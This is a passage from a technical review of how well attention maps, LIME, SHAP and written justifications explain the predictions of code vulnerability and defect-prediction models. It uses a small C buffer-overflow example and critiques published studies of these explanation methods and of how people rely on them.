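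- **Cut-off functions.** The detectors could read at most 510 tokens of code, and 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable test functions were longer. A flawed line beyond the limit can't receive any colour.
- **The PrimeVul rows.** An F1 of 0.17 requires catching at least 9% of the vulnerable functions. The average alignment for the caught functions would then be at most 0.0005 with first-layer attention, hundreds of times lower than for the other detectors. Missed functions can't explain so large a gap, and neither do Pintore and colleagues, so these rows deserve little weight.
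- **The attention formula.** As printed, it adds up the attention that each token *gives*, which is the same for every token. Lines would rank purely by their number of tokens, and the first and last layers would give identical results. The results differ, so the program must have computed something else, most likely the attention that each token receives. Pintore and colleagues print the same formula in the journal version of 2026.

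Some detectors may also rely on something that isn't on any particular line, such as formatting. LineVul and the CodeBERT detector start from the same pretrained model, yet their F1 scores after training on BigVul are 0.91 and 0.40. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* reports that LineVul scored only 0.39 on BigVul after all spacing and line breaks were replaced with single spaces. The paper does not investigate the gap, and other differences in the set-up may contribute to it. But if LineVul did use formatting to predict the label, no line map could show this, because formatting runs through the whole function.

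### Risky statements and the path to a bug

*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* compares highlights with two descriptions of a bug. The first lists statements where bugs typically occur, such as calls to `strcpy` or `malloc`, pointer accesses, and additions that might overflow. The second is the full path to the bug, reported by Infer, which finds bugs by analysing code without running it. In `greet`, the path would include the 32-byte buffer, the check against 64 and the copy.

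For a description of $k$ tokens, the researchers took the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and divided the number of tokens in both sets by the number in at least one. For attention, the median overlap with the risky statements was 10% to 20% across four models and four datasets. Four other explanation methods gave similar results. The median overlap with the bug paths was below 7%.

An overlap of 20% between two sets of equal size means a third of the highlighted tokens belong to risky statements. The list of risky statements covers nearly every pointer access and addition, so they could easily fill a third of a C function, and random highlighting would then overlap with them just as much. The low overlap with bug paths matters more to a developer. The flaw in `greet` comes from the relation between 32 and 64, and a map that colours only the familiar dangerous call doesn't show that relation.

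The researchers then copied the risky statements to the front of each input to draw the models' attention to them. The overlap between attention and these statements rose by between 51% and 232%, and F1 scores improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But LineVul's F1 score on BigVul fell from 39.5% to 36.4%, even though its highlights now looked more like a security expert's. Part of the increase in overlap was automatic, because the copies also counted as risky statements and made the target larger.

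### Right about the detector, wrong about the flaw

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, measured separately whether an explanation matches the detector's behavior and whether it points to the flaw. They tested ten explanation methods, none of them attention maps, on seven older detectors that process code as graphs or with recurrent networks. But a developer would use the resulting highlights in the same way as attention highlights.

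To measure fidelity, they masked the highlighted parts of a function and recorded how far the predicted probability of a vulnerability fell. They also calculated how much of the flaw the highlights covered, separately for the lines where the flaw takes effect (line 6 in `greet`) and the lines that a fix changes (line 4).

On synthetic test programs, one method had a fidelity of 74% to 92% for the IVDetect detector, but it covered only 7% to 64% of the lines where the flaw takes effect and 18% to 66% of the lines that a fix changes. These ranges are probably wide partly because the number of highlighted parts varied from one to seven. Results on real code were worse. For a recurrent detector, the best method's top seven tokens covered 9% of the tokens in the changed lines. Random tokens covered 5%, and a perfect choice would have covered 30%.

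Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors. Fidelity alone is not enough for a developer who wants to find the flaw. But if a detector has learned a bad rule, a correct explanation of it should have high fidelity and low coverage. Without the fidelity score, a developer could not tell that explanation from a map that misrepresents the detector.

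Their clearest evidence of bad rules uses no explanations. They took 100 correctly flagged functions from each of six synthetic datasets and repaired them by hand in ways that did not occur in the training data. For example, one function copies 99 characters from a 50-character buffer. The dataset's fix enlarges the buffer to 100 characters, while one hand-made fix copies only 50 characters.

The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired functions as safe, at least 55 percentage points less than for the datasets' own fixes. A developer could similarly make `greet` safe by enlarging `buf` to 65 bytes, but a detector that had only learned to look for a smaller limit would still flag the function.

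Better training data can change which lines are highlighted. Cheng and colleagues retrained a detector called Reveal on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions that differed in little except the fix. With one gradient-based method, the top five highlights then covered 64% of the changed lines, up from 37%, but 35% of the lines where the flaw takes effect, down from 56%. This makes sense, because a detector can't distinguish `greet` from its fixed version by line 6, which is the same in both, and has to use the number on line 4. A faithful map of a good detector may therefore leave the dangerous call uncoloured, which could puzzle a developer who expects to see it in red.

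This also affects how to read the low alignment scores on BigVul, where the line labels come from the code that fixes changed. If the fix for `greet` changes only line 4, a highlight on line 6 counts as a mistake, even though it would lead most C programmers straight to the overflow.

### When the map agrees with a wrong answer

When a large language model names the line it identifies as flawed, a developer can compare that answer with an attention map. *If LLMs Would Just Look* describes a case in which the answer and the map agreed but were both wrong. The researchers inserted a flaw into line 70 of a program and asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to find it. The model named lines 18, 82 and 92, which also received more attention than the other lines. Line 70 received little.

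The map may well have been faithful to the answer, but it was not independent evidence that the answer was right, and a developer could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. When the prompt told the model to pay attention to line 70, its attention to that line rose and it identified the flaw. The same instruction did not cause a false alarm in the clean version of the program. This single program doesn't show how often maps agree with wrong answers.

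The researchers' method, LOVA, repeats this instruction for every line and records how the model's attention changes each time. A second network uses these changes to judge which lines are vulnerable. On BigVul, 37.6% of the lines that LOVA marked were vulnerable, compared with 7.8% when the researchers asked the model directly. But LOVA found only 13.2% of all vulnerable lines, compared with 43.4% for asking directly. Its top-ranked line was correct for 24.5% of the functions, compared with 20.6% for asking directly and 23.0% for asking with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The gain was much larger for whole C files, where the corresponding figures were 35.8%, 5.1% and 7.3%.

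The comparison gives LOVA an advantage, because its second network learns from labelled lines and the model that answers directly does not. The results still suggest that changes in attention contain useful information about flaws. But they give no reason to trust an ordinary attention map more, since it uses neither LOVA's repeated instructions nor its trained network.

### Highlights that support a weak explanation

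Some tools highlight code without using attention. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues train a model to write out the vulnerable line and then match its output to the most similar real line. They report that this works better than highlights from explanation methods. In *X-LocVul*, Le and Huynh (2026) examine a similar system that also writes an explanation of the flaw.

The line-writing model's output did not exactly match any real line in 91% of cases. Choosing the most similar real line ensures that the developer sees a line that exists, and this was the labelled line 84% of the time. In the other 16%, a developer could not tell from the highlight that it was wrong.

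Le and Huynh then gave a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) different information about 50 vulnerable functions and asked it to explain the flaws. Two raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing what information the model had received.

| Information given with the function | Support from evidence | Correctness of the cause | Explanations with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
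| None | 2.27 | 1.40 | 90% |
| Predicted line | 3.42 | 1.34 | 90% |
| Correct line and type of flaw | 4.43 | 1.86 | 87% |

A predicted line made the explanations look better supported without making them more correct about the cause. Even with the correct line and type of flaw, most explanations contained unsupported claims, and the improvement in the cause score wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment shows that a highlight can make a wrong explanation more convincing, although a larger model would probably write better explanations. Attention maps carry the same risk if a tool displays them next to a written explanation.

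### What is known about people?

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested whether highlights help people judge a model. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, and showed them a neural network's classifications of bird photographs. One group saw only the classifications. Five groups also saw highlighted regions of the images, and three saw other kinds of explanation, such as which changes to an image would have changed its classification.

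Participants then had to predict whether the network would be right or wrong. The groups with highlights did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. People shown concepts that influenced the network's answer, or changes that would alter it, did significantly better than those shown highlights. They also rated these explanations above 7 out of 9 for usefulness, while the highlights scored 1.5 to 2.1.

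The title of Akula and Zhu's paper is stronger than their experiment supports. They use "attention" for any highlighted image region, and none of the five methods they tested, which include LIME, displays attention weights. Their participants also judged birds, which few people can identify for themselves, whereas a C programmer can check a highlighted line of code. The result is still a reason not to assume that highlights improve people's judgement, but it does not show that highlights made people trust wrong answers.

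None of the code studies above gave developers a flagged function and recorded whether the highlights helped them find the flaw. Pintore and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared highlights with labelled lines, and Le and Huynh's raters scored written explanations. The harm to developers in these studies is therefore inferred from where the highlights fall rather than measured.

The inference is plausible, but the amount of harm depends on how people use the map. A developer who reads the whole function and uses the map only to decide where to start loses a few minutes when the map is wrong, while someone who reads only the coloured lines can miss the flaw. Students who compared maps of a code generation model often remained sceptical of it, so some developers may ignore highlights that look odd, even faithful ones.

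To measure the harm, researchers would need to have developers search for known flaws without highlights, with the flaw highlighted, and with a harmless but suspicious line highlighted, such as a safe `memcpy`. They would record how long the developers took, whether they found the flaw, and whether they declared the function safe after checking only the highlighted lines. Some functions should contain no flaw, to show whether highlights also lead developers to "repair" correct code.

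## What makes a justification checkable by a developer?

A tool that flags `greet` could report "the detector relied on line 4" or "line 4 lets through names that overflow `buf`". The first statement explains the model and the second justifies the model's claim, and a developer would test them differently.

To test the explanation, the developer edits line 4 and runs the detector again. If the predicted probability stays at 0.94 whatever the line contains, the explanation is probably false.

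A developer can test the justification without the detector. A name of 40 characters passes the check on line 4, and `strcpy` then writes 41 bytes, including the final zero, into a 32-byte buffer. The developer can confirm this by reading three lines, or by calling the function with such a name under a memory checker, a tool that reports writes outside a buffer.

The explanation and the justification can each be true when the other is false. If the detector relies on the logging call, the explanation is false, but the justification is still true because the name overflows the buffer. If someone has already changed 64 to 31 and the detector still flags the function because of that line, the explanation is true but the justification is false. A developer needs the justification to decide whether to repair `greet`, and the explanation to decide whether to keep using the detector.

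### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they allow people to verify the AI's answer. They consider cases in which an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Their standard is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The argument has roughly these steps:

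1. To outperform both, the person has to accept the AI's correct answers and catch its mistakes.
2. Someone who can't check an answer has to trust it blindly or disregard it.
3. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which rarely shows whether the answer is right.
4. Such explanations therefore don't produce complementary performance, but explanations that make checking cheap can.

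The main example is an AI that reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Tracing the path is quick, even if finding it takes a long time.

They support the argument with a table of 29 experimental results. They classify the explanations in 24 of these as not allowing verification. Most of those explanations showed which words or attributes had influenced the model. In 21 of the 24, the person and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three, the team did better than either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five results, which involved mazes and various kinds of question answering, the explanations allowed verification and the team did better than either member alone.

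The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. The five successes also come from tasks with definite answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the success is due to the explanations and how much to the tasks.

On this account, highlighting is sometimes useful. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't tell from highlighted praise in a mixed film review whether the review is positive overall.

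Step 2 is too strong, as one of Fok and Weld's own examples shows. A photographer who knows that automatic exposure fails on snow can override it there without any explanation. Similarly, a developer who has learned that a detector overreacts to logging calls can discount some of its warnings. A faithful explanation could teach the developer this, and they accept that faithful explanations help people debug a model and learn its limits. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability only for an isolated decision.

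Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, object that an explanation can be useful without allowing verification. Let $R$ be the best average score that an ideal decision maker could reach with given information. If $X$ is the input, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two, then

$$R_{X,\hat{Y},Z}=R_{X,\hat{Y}}$$

Everything needed to find the overflow is in the eight lines of `greet`, so an ideal reader would gain nothing from the explanation. Real readers miss things, and an explanation can help them merely by prompting them to look again.

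In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that the model had used raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although Fok and Weld classify those highlights as unverifiable. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, so most of the gain probably didn't depend on which words were highlighted. The result is also compatible with Fok and Weld's claim about complementary performance, which requires people with the AI's help to do better than both the AI alone and people without help.

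### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Many researchers call a person's reliance on an AI appropriate if the person accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They object that nobody can judge it until the outcome is known, and that identical behaviour can be judged in opposite ways. For example, if a bank follows the same AI advice on two identical loan applications and only one borrower repays, its reliance would be appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

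They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if a developer follows the AI whenever they should expect it to do better than they would alone. Suppose nine in ten of a detector's warnings are real, and a developer working alone would judge seven in ten of them correctly. Accepting every warning is then a better strategy than judging the warnings alone, even though one in ten will be false.

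A conclusive check removes the conflict between the answer the developer expected and the actual one, as when the developer watches a 40-character name overflow the buffer.

### Is code an exception?

Fok and Weld believe that for most tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to check. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend, because the answer depends partly on chance and on events that haven't happened. In other tasks, the person doesn't know enough to recognise a correct answer.

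Code seems much more favourable, since developers can run, edit and test it. Like the path drawn through the maze, the 40-character name for `greet` may be hard to find but is easy to try.

However, one input can prove that a function is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because "safe" is a claim about every possible input. For example, a name that causes no overflow doesn't prove that `greet` is safe.

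Running a program also shows only what it does, and whether it should do that depends on what its users want. No test can show whether code is pleasant to maintain. Some checks take a lot of work because the developer first has to get a large project to build. Code is therefore an exception for some claims, including many about security flaws, but not for all.

### Four criteria

A justification is checkable in a useful sense if it meets four criteria:

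1. The claim is specific. "A 40-character name overflows `buf`" identifies an input and an effect, whereas "this function handles memory unsafely" could mean many things.
2. The claim could turn out false. Some possible result of the check would refute it.
3. Checking costs less than solving the task afresh.
4. The check bears on the decision. If every caller of `greet` already limits names to 20 characters, the overflow is real but may not justify an emergency repair.

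The table applies them to the claim about the 40-character name and to an attention map, for a developer deciding whether to repair `greet`.

| Criterion | "A 40-character name overflows `buf`" | Attention map with line 6 in red |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes | No, it marks a place but no kind of flaw |
| Could turn out false | Yes, if the copy fits into 32 bytes | Only if the reader adds a claim |
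| Cheaper than starting afresh | Yes, one input and three lines | Partly, it suggests where to start |
| Bears on the decision | Yes, unless no caller passes such a name | No, even a faithful map shows only what the detector used |

The attention map comes closest to meeting the third criterion. In a 200-line function, a developer can read three red lines quickly. But if those lines look harmless, the developer still has to read the other 197 before dismissing the warning. If one of the red lines contains `strcpy`, the developer still has to find the buffer size and the length check, which is most of the original task.

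A developer could test the map if it came with a rule such as "deleting the red line lowers the predicted probability most." The test would only check a claim about the detector, so it would not show whether `greet` needs repair.

### Does cheaper checking reduce overreliance?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answers affects overreliance. Across five studies, 731 participants had to choose the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted.

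On the largest mazes, drawing the AI's path reduced overreliance. On small and medium mazes it made no clear difference, perhaps because people could solve those without much help. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation because they took so much effort to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent per correct maze also reduced overreliance.

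These results support the third criterion, but the experiment's design favored explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so a careful reader could always find the error. A model that misjudges code may give a reason with no such visible error.

The nearest experiment with programmers is much smaller. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people AI-written Python code to assess. Eight used an editor that continuously displayed the program's values as it ran, and the other nine had to run the code and print values themselves. On two tasks with fixed suggestions, all six failures to judge the code correctly occurred in the group without the display. Three were people accepting wrong code, and three were people running out of time before they finished checking. With so few participants, the difference was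 not statistically significant on either task (p = 0.206).

Developers may also skip easy checks if nobody else makes them. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy each other's habits. Making checks take less effort did not prevent widespread overreliance by itself, because people still copied colleagues who didn't check. Making checks visible to others worked better. As a simulation result, this suggests a mechanism but can't show how large the effect is in real teams.

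### Checking takes time

In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants judge warnings from a static analyser, which finds flaws by applying rules to code without running it. A language model explained each warning. Participants used two versions of the explanation tool, and the newer one tied its explanations more closely to the code, the analyser's rule and the path unsafe data takes through the program.

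Participants judged 53% of the warnings correctly with the newer version and 46% with the older one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About half the warnings were real, so neither figure is clearly better than guessing, although "unsure" answers counted as wrong. Participants proposed correct repairs for 41% of the real flaws with the newer version and 19% with the older one (p = 0.069). The two versions differed in several ways, and both let participants follow the data through the code, so the experiment doesn't compare checkable explanations with uncheckable ones.

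Participants took a median of 3.5 minutes per warning. At that rate, a scan with 1,000 warnings would take 58 hours to review. Participants got faster with practice, but most reached only two or three warnings in the 15 minutes allowed. Even when each justification is quick to check, checking them all can take too long if a tool produces hundreds.

Trust in the assessments hardly changed between the versions. Johnson and colleagues had expected it to rise, but I don't think this counts against the design. In the interviews, 20 of the 24 participants wanted the developer to keep the final judgement, and a good justification should lead people to check the code without making them more willing to believe the tool.

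### An easy check can test the wrong thing

Calling `greet` with a ten-character name is a quick, specific and repeatable test for a developer, but it doesn't exercise the flaw. The same problem arises when a model supplies the check.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, surveyed 86 Python programmers online about AI-written assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers saw functions with assertions about their results and judged whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

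One function returns the sorted values that two lists share, without repeats. Only 10% of participants noticed that an assertion about it was wrong. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Running the two examples in the function's documentation would not have exposed the mistake, because neither has a repeated value in the first list. The assertion meets the first two criteria, but it is difficult to choose an input that tests it.

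### When a reason replaces scrutiny

Kaufman and colleagues also added comments that explained the assertions in English. Even accurate comments did not improve people's judgements. Comments that left out part of the condition led to less accurate judgements than accurate comments did, and made people more confident than having no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). One participant in the study by Ferdowsi and colleagues chose a suggestion partly because a comment in it described resolving ties alphabetically, which the code did not do.

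A wrong reason can also cause a developer to reject a correct warning. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 30.3% of language models' correct verdicts on vulnerabilities came with invented or causally wrong reasoning. *TitanCA* (2026), which draws lessons from a vulnerability search system, reports that developers tend to drop the whole warning when they recognise such a reason as irrelevant.

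More capable models don't necessarily give justifications that make their mistakes easier to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well justifications help readers separate right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the justification. The score averages the four groups' shares of correct judgements when readers see the justification. Because the groups count equally, a reader can't score well by accepting every answer from a model that is usually right.

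On mathematical and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers. Most of these readers were language models. In a small test, 19 students judged 84% of the answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them.

Zhu and colleagues found that adding information from outside the original answer reliably helped, but rewriting the justifications in a clearer or more structured style did not. For mathematics, they compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim. They did not test code, where a developer can get outside information by running the program.

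## Can a local surrogate model justify a prediction?

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex model's outputs on variants of one input. A surrogate for `greet` might give `strcpy` a score of +0.4 and the length check a score of −0.2. Unlike attention weights, these scores translate into expected changes in the detector's output, so deleting the length check should raise the predicted probability by about 0.2. A developer can test this by deleting the check and running the detector again.

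A surrogate is therefore a checkable explanation of the detector, but it doesn't justify the detector's claim that `greet` is vulnerable. Surrogates can also misrepresent the detector, and the usual measure of their quality can hide this.

### How LIME builds a surrogate

The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for text and images. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works equally well with CodeBERT or with a commercial model behind a web service. Applied to code, it has five steps:

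1. Divide the function into parts, either tokens or lines.
2. Create variants by switching off random parts. The usual default is 5,000 variants.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original function.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts are present, using only a few of the parts.

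The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output on variant $z$, $g(z)$ is the surrogate's prediction of that output, and $\pi(z)$ is the weight for closeness. The sum measures how badly the surrogate fits nearby variants, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes its complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words would take too long, so they chose words with Lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refitted their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

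The usual weight of a variant $z$ is $\pi(z)=\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the variant and the original and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which $D^2$ is the number of parts switched off.

LIME can expose bad rules. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of new posts correctly. The surrogate for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A surrogate could reveal the same kind of problem in a vulnerability detector that relies on `log_info`.

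Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing the user the result.

### A good fit that misses an interaction

Suppose another invented detector looks at only three parts of `greet`. Let $a$ be 1 if the line with `strcpy` is present and 0 if it is absent. Let $b$ do the same for the length check (lines 4 and 5 together) and $c$ for the logging call. The detector's output is

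$$f=0.1+0.6a-0.4ab+0.1c$$

The interaction term $-0.4ab$ means that the length check lowers the score only when the function also calls `strcpy`. The complete function scores 0.4. If the tool flags functions above 0.5, it misses the overflow in `greet`, because the detector lowers the score for a length check without comparing the check's limit with the size of the buffer.

Three parts allow only eight variants, so we can try them all. A linear model fitted to the eight outputs with equal weights is

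$$g=0.2+0.4a-0.2b+0.1c$$

| `strcpy` | Length check | Logging call | Detector | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each of the surrogate's predictions is off by 0.1. The squared errors add up to 0.08, and the squared differences between the detector's outputs and their average add up to 0.50. The surrogate therefore accounts for 1 − 0.08/0.50 = 84% of the variation in the detector's outputs ($R^2=0.84$).

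The surrogate is wrong about the most interesting edit, deleting the length check. It predicts that this will raise the detector's score by 0.2, but a developer can see with a single run that the score rises from 0.4 to 0.8. A second run shows that deleting the check changes nothing if `strcpy` is already gone. The coefficient of −0.2 is the average of the check's effect with `strcpy` present (−0.4) and with it absent (zero), so it is wrong in both cases.

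Giving more weight to variants close to the original brings the surrogate nearer to the effect of single deletions. But the coefficients then depend on the width of the neighbourhood:

| Weighting of the variants | `strcpy` | Length check | Logging call |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| $\sigma^2=1$ | 0.31 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| Extremely narrow | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, `strcpy` seems twice as important as the length check, but in an extremely narrow neighbourhood it seems half as important. The detector and the function are the same in all three rows. Anyone who publishes such an explanation should state the neighbourhood's width, just as anyone who draws an attention map should state the layer.

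### SHAP: averaging over subsets

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, avoids the choice of a width. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The effect of a line can depend on which other lines are present, so SHAP averages that effect over all subsets of the other lines. With $F$ as the set of all parts, the score of part $i$ is

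$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The bracket contains the change in the output when part $i$ joins the subset $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$ when all parts arrive in random order. For the length check in the example, the subsets are:

| Parts already present | Weight | Effect of adding the length check |
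|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 |
| `strcpy` | 1/6 | −0.4 |
| Logging call | 1/6 | 0 |
| `strcpy` and logging call | 1/3 | −0.4 |

The weighted average is −0.2. The same calculation gives 0.4 for `strcpy` and 0.1 for the logging call. The detector outputs 0.1 when all three parts are absent, and adding the three values to this gives 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, its output for the complete function. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The equally weighted linear fit lacks it because it gives 0.5 for the complete function.

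Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a part absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that a part's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context.

Even with these properties, Shapley values don't show the interaction. The length check still gets −0.2, and a developer who reads this as the effect of deleting the check will still be wrong by a factor of two, because a Shapley value divides the output fairly among the parts and doesn't predict the result of a particular edit.

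The number of subsets doubles with every part, so a 200-line function has about $10^{60}$ of them. Scoring larger units, such as whole functions, reduces the number. For everything else, Lundberg and Lee devised Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to a sample of variants as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

for a variant that keeps $k$ of $M$ parts. These weights are symmetric. A variant with one line left out of 200 counts as much as a variant with one line missing, although the detector's training data probably contained nothing like the former. The formula even gives infinite weight to the variant with no parts at all, so the surrogate has to match the model's output there exactly. LIME would treat that variant as the least relevant of all.

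### Ranking lines in defect prediction

Software engineering researchers have used surrogates mostly for defect prediction, for example to find the risky lines in a file that a model has flagged. *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (Wattanakriengkrai, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2020) examined 32 releases of nine Java projects and found that typically only 1.2% to 2.5% of the lines in a defective file were defective. It counted a line as defective if a later bug fix changed it.

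Line-DP trains a model on how often each token occurs in each file. LIME then identifies the tokens that pushed the model towards "defective", and Line-DP marks every line that contains one of them. It found 61% of the defective lines on average but also marked 47% of the clean ones. It beat six alternatives, including random guessing and the bug-finding tools PMD and ErrorProne, and took about ten seconds.

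At those average rates, in a 1,000-line file with 20 defective lines, Line-DP would mark about 12 defective lines and 460 clean ones. One in 39 marked lines would be defective, compared with one in 50 in the whole file. The ranking also helps only modestly. A developer who reads the top-ranked 20% of the lines finds 27% of the defective ones, compared with 20% on average in random order.

The way Line-DP turns tokens into lines probably causes many of the false alarms. If `buf` counted as a risky token in `greet`, Line-DP would flag lines 3, 6 and 7. The underlying model doesn't use token order, so it can't distinguish a dangerous use of `buf` from a harmless one, and a faithful surrogate can't either.

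Surrogates can also explain predictions based on metrics, which are measurements of a file and its history. In their overview article *Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, Tantithamthavorn, Jiarpakdee and Grundy describe a file with a predicted risk of 70%. According to LIME, the three main factors were the many lines that declare classes and methods, the many developers who had worked on the file, and the low share of code that any one of them owned. They suggest that developers reduce the number of declarations and people involved.

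That advice assumes that the features behind the model's prediction cause bugs. Files that many people edit may have more bugs because they are central and complicated. Having fewer people edit such a file would then lower its predicted risk without removing any bugs.

### TimeLIME: advice with a precedent

LIME's advice may also be impractical. Peng and Menzies (2021), in *How to Improve AI Tools (by Adding in SE Knowledge)*, noticed that it kept recommending kinds of change that had never occurred in a project's history. Their version, TimeLIME, limits the advice to metrics with a precedent for change. They tested it on three consecutive releases of each of eight Java projects:

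1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 20 metrics from the oldest release.
2. Run LIME on the files that had reported bugs in the middle release.
3. Keep only the advice about the five metrics that had changed most between those two releases, measured by the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation.
4. Compare the advice with what developers had changed by the newest release.

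TimeLIME recommended fewer than five changes per file on average. Its advice resembled the developers' actual changes more closely than plain LIME's, which did no better than random advice. TimeLIME came first in seven of the eight projects on a score that combines this overlap with the number of bugs removed. Peng and Menzies report in their other paper on the tool, *Defect Reduction Planning (using TimeLIME)* (2020), that it won eight of nine trials, with a median overlap of 80%.

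The overlap score seems to favour short plans, though. It counts a metric as a match if the metric's later value falls within the recommended range. In Peng and Menzies's illustration, three of four metrics match, but one of the three stayed at 0.2, within its recommended range of 0.1 to 0.3. A plan that recommends changing few metrics will therefore match on the rest whenever developers also leave them alone.

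The score for removing bugs has a related weakness. For file $i$, let $s_i$ be the overlap and $n_i$ the number of bugs removed. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i n_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

A planner with an overlap of 0.8 on every file would score 0.8 regardless of what happened to the bugs, and one with an overlap of 0.5 would score 0.5. Part of TimeLIME's advantage in "defect reduction" may therefore be its higher overlap counted a second time. Peng and Menzies point out that their test shows only a historical association and can't prove that the advice removes bugs.

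The idea behind TimeLIME is still sensible because past changes show what developers in a project can realistically do, although they don't show that making similar changes will repair the file.

### The replication on nine projects

Jiarpakdee and colleagues had reported promising results for LIME and BreakDown, a similar method that adds up the metrics' contributions one after another. Shin, Aleithan and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction*, used the same data, 32 versions of nine Java projects, and reached the opposite conclusion.

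Researchers built pairs of defect prediction models that differed in one respect, selected the files that both predicted to be buggy, and compared the ten most important metrics in the two models' explanations.

| Difference between the two models | Shared metrics, LIME | Shared metrics, BreakDown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data rebalanced or not | 61% | 71% |
| Type of model | 56% | 64% |
| Version of the project used for training | 52% | 59% |
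| Project used for training | 48% | 51% |

These figures are even weaker when compared with chance. Each model had only 22 to 27 metrics left after closely related ones were removed, so two random lists of ten from the same set would share 37% to 45% of their metrics on average. In one example, a logistic regression and a decision tree both flagged the file `ActiveMQConnection.java`, but their explanations shared only two metrics out of ten.

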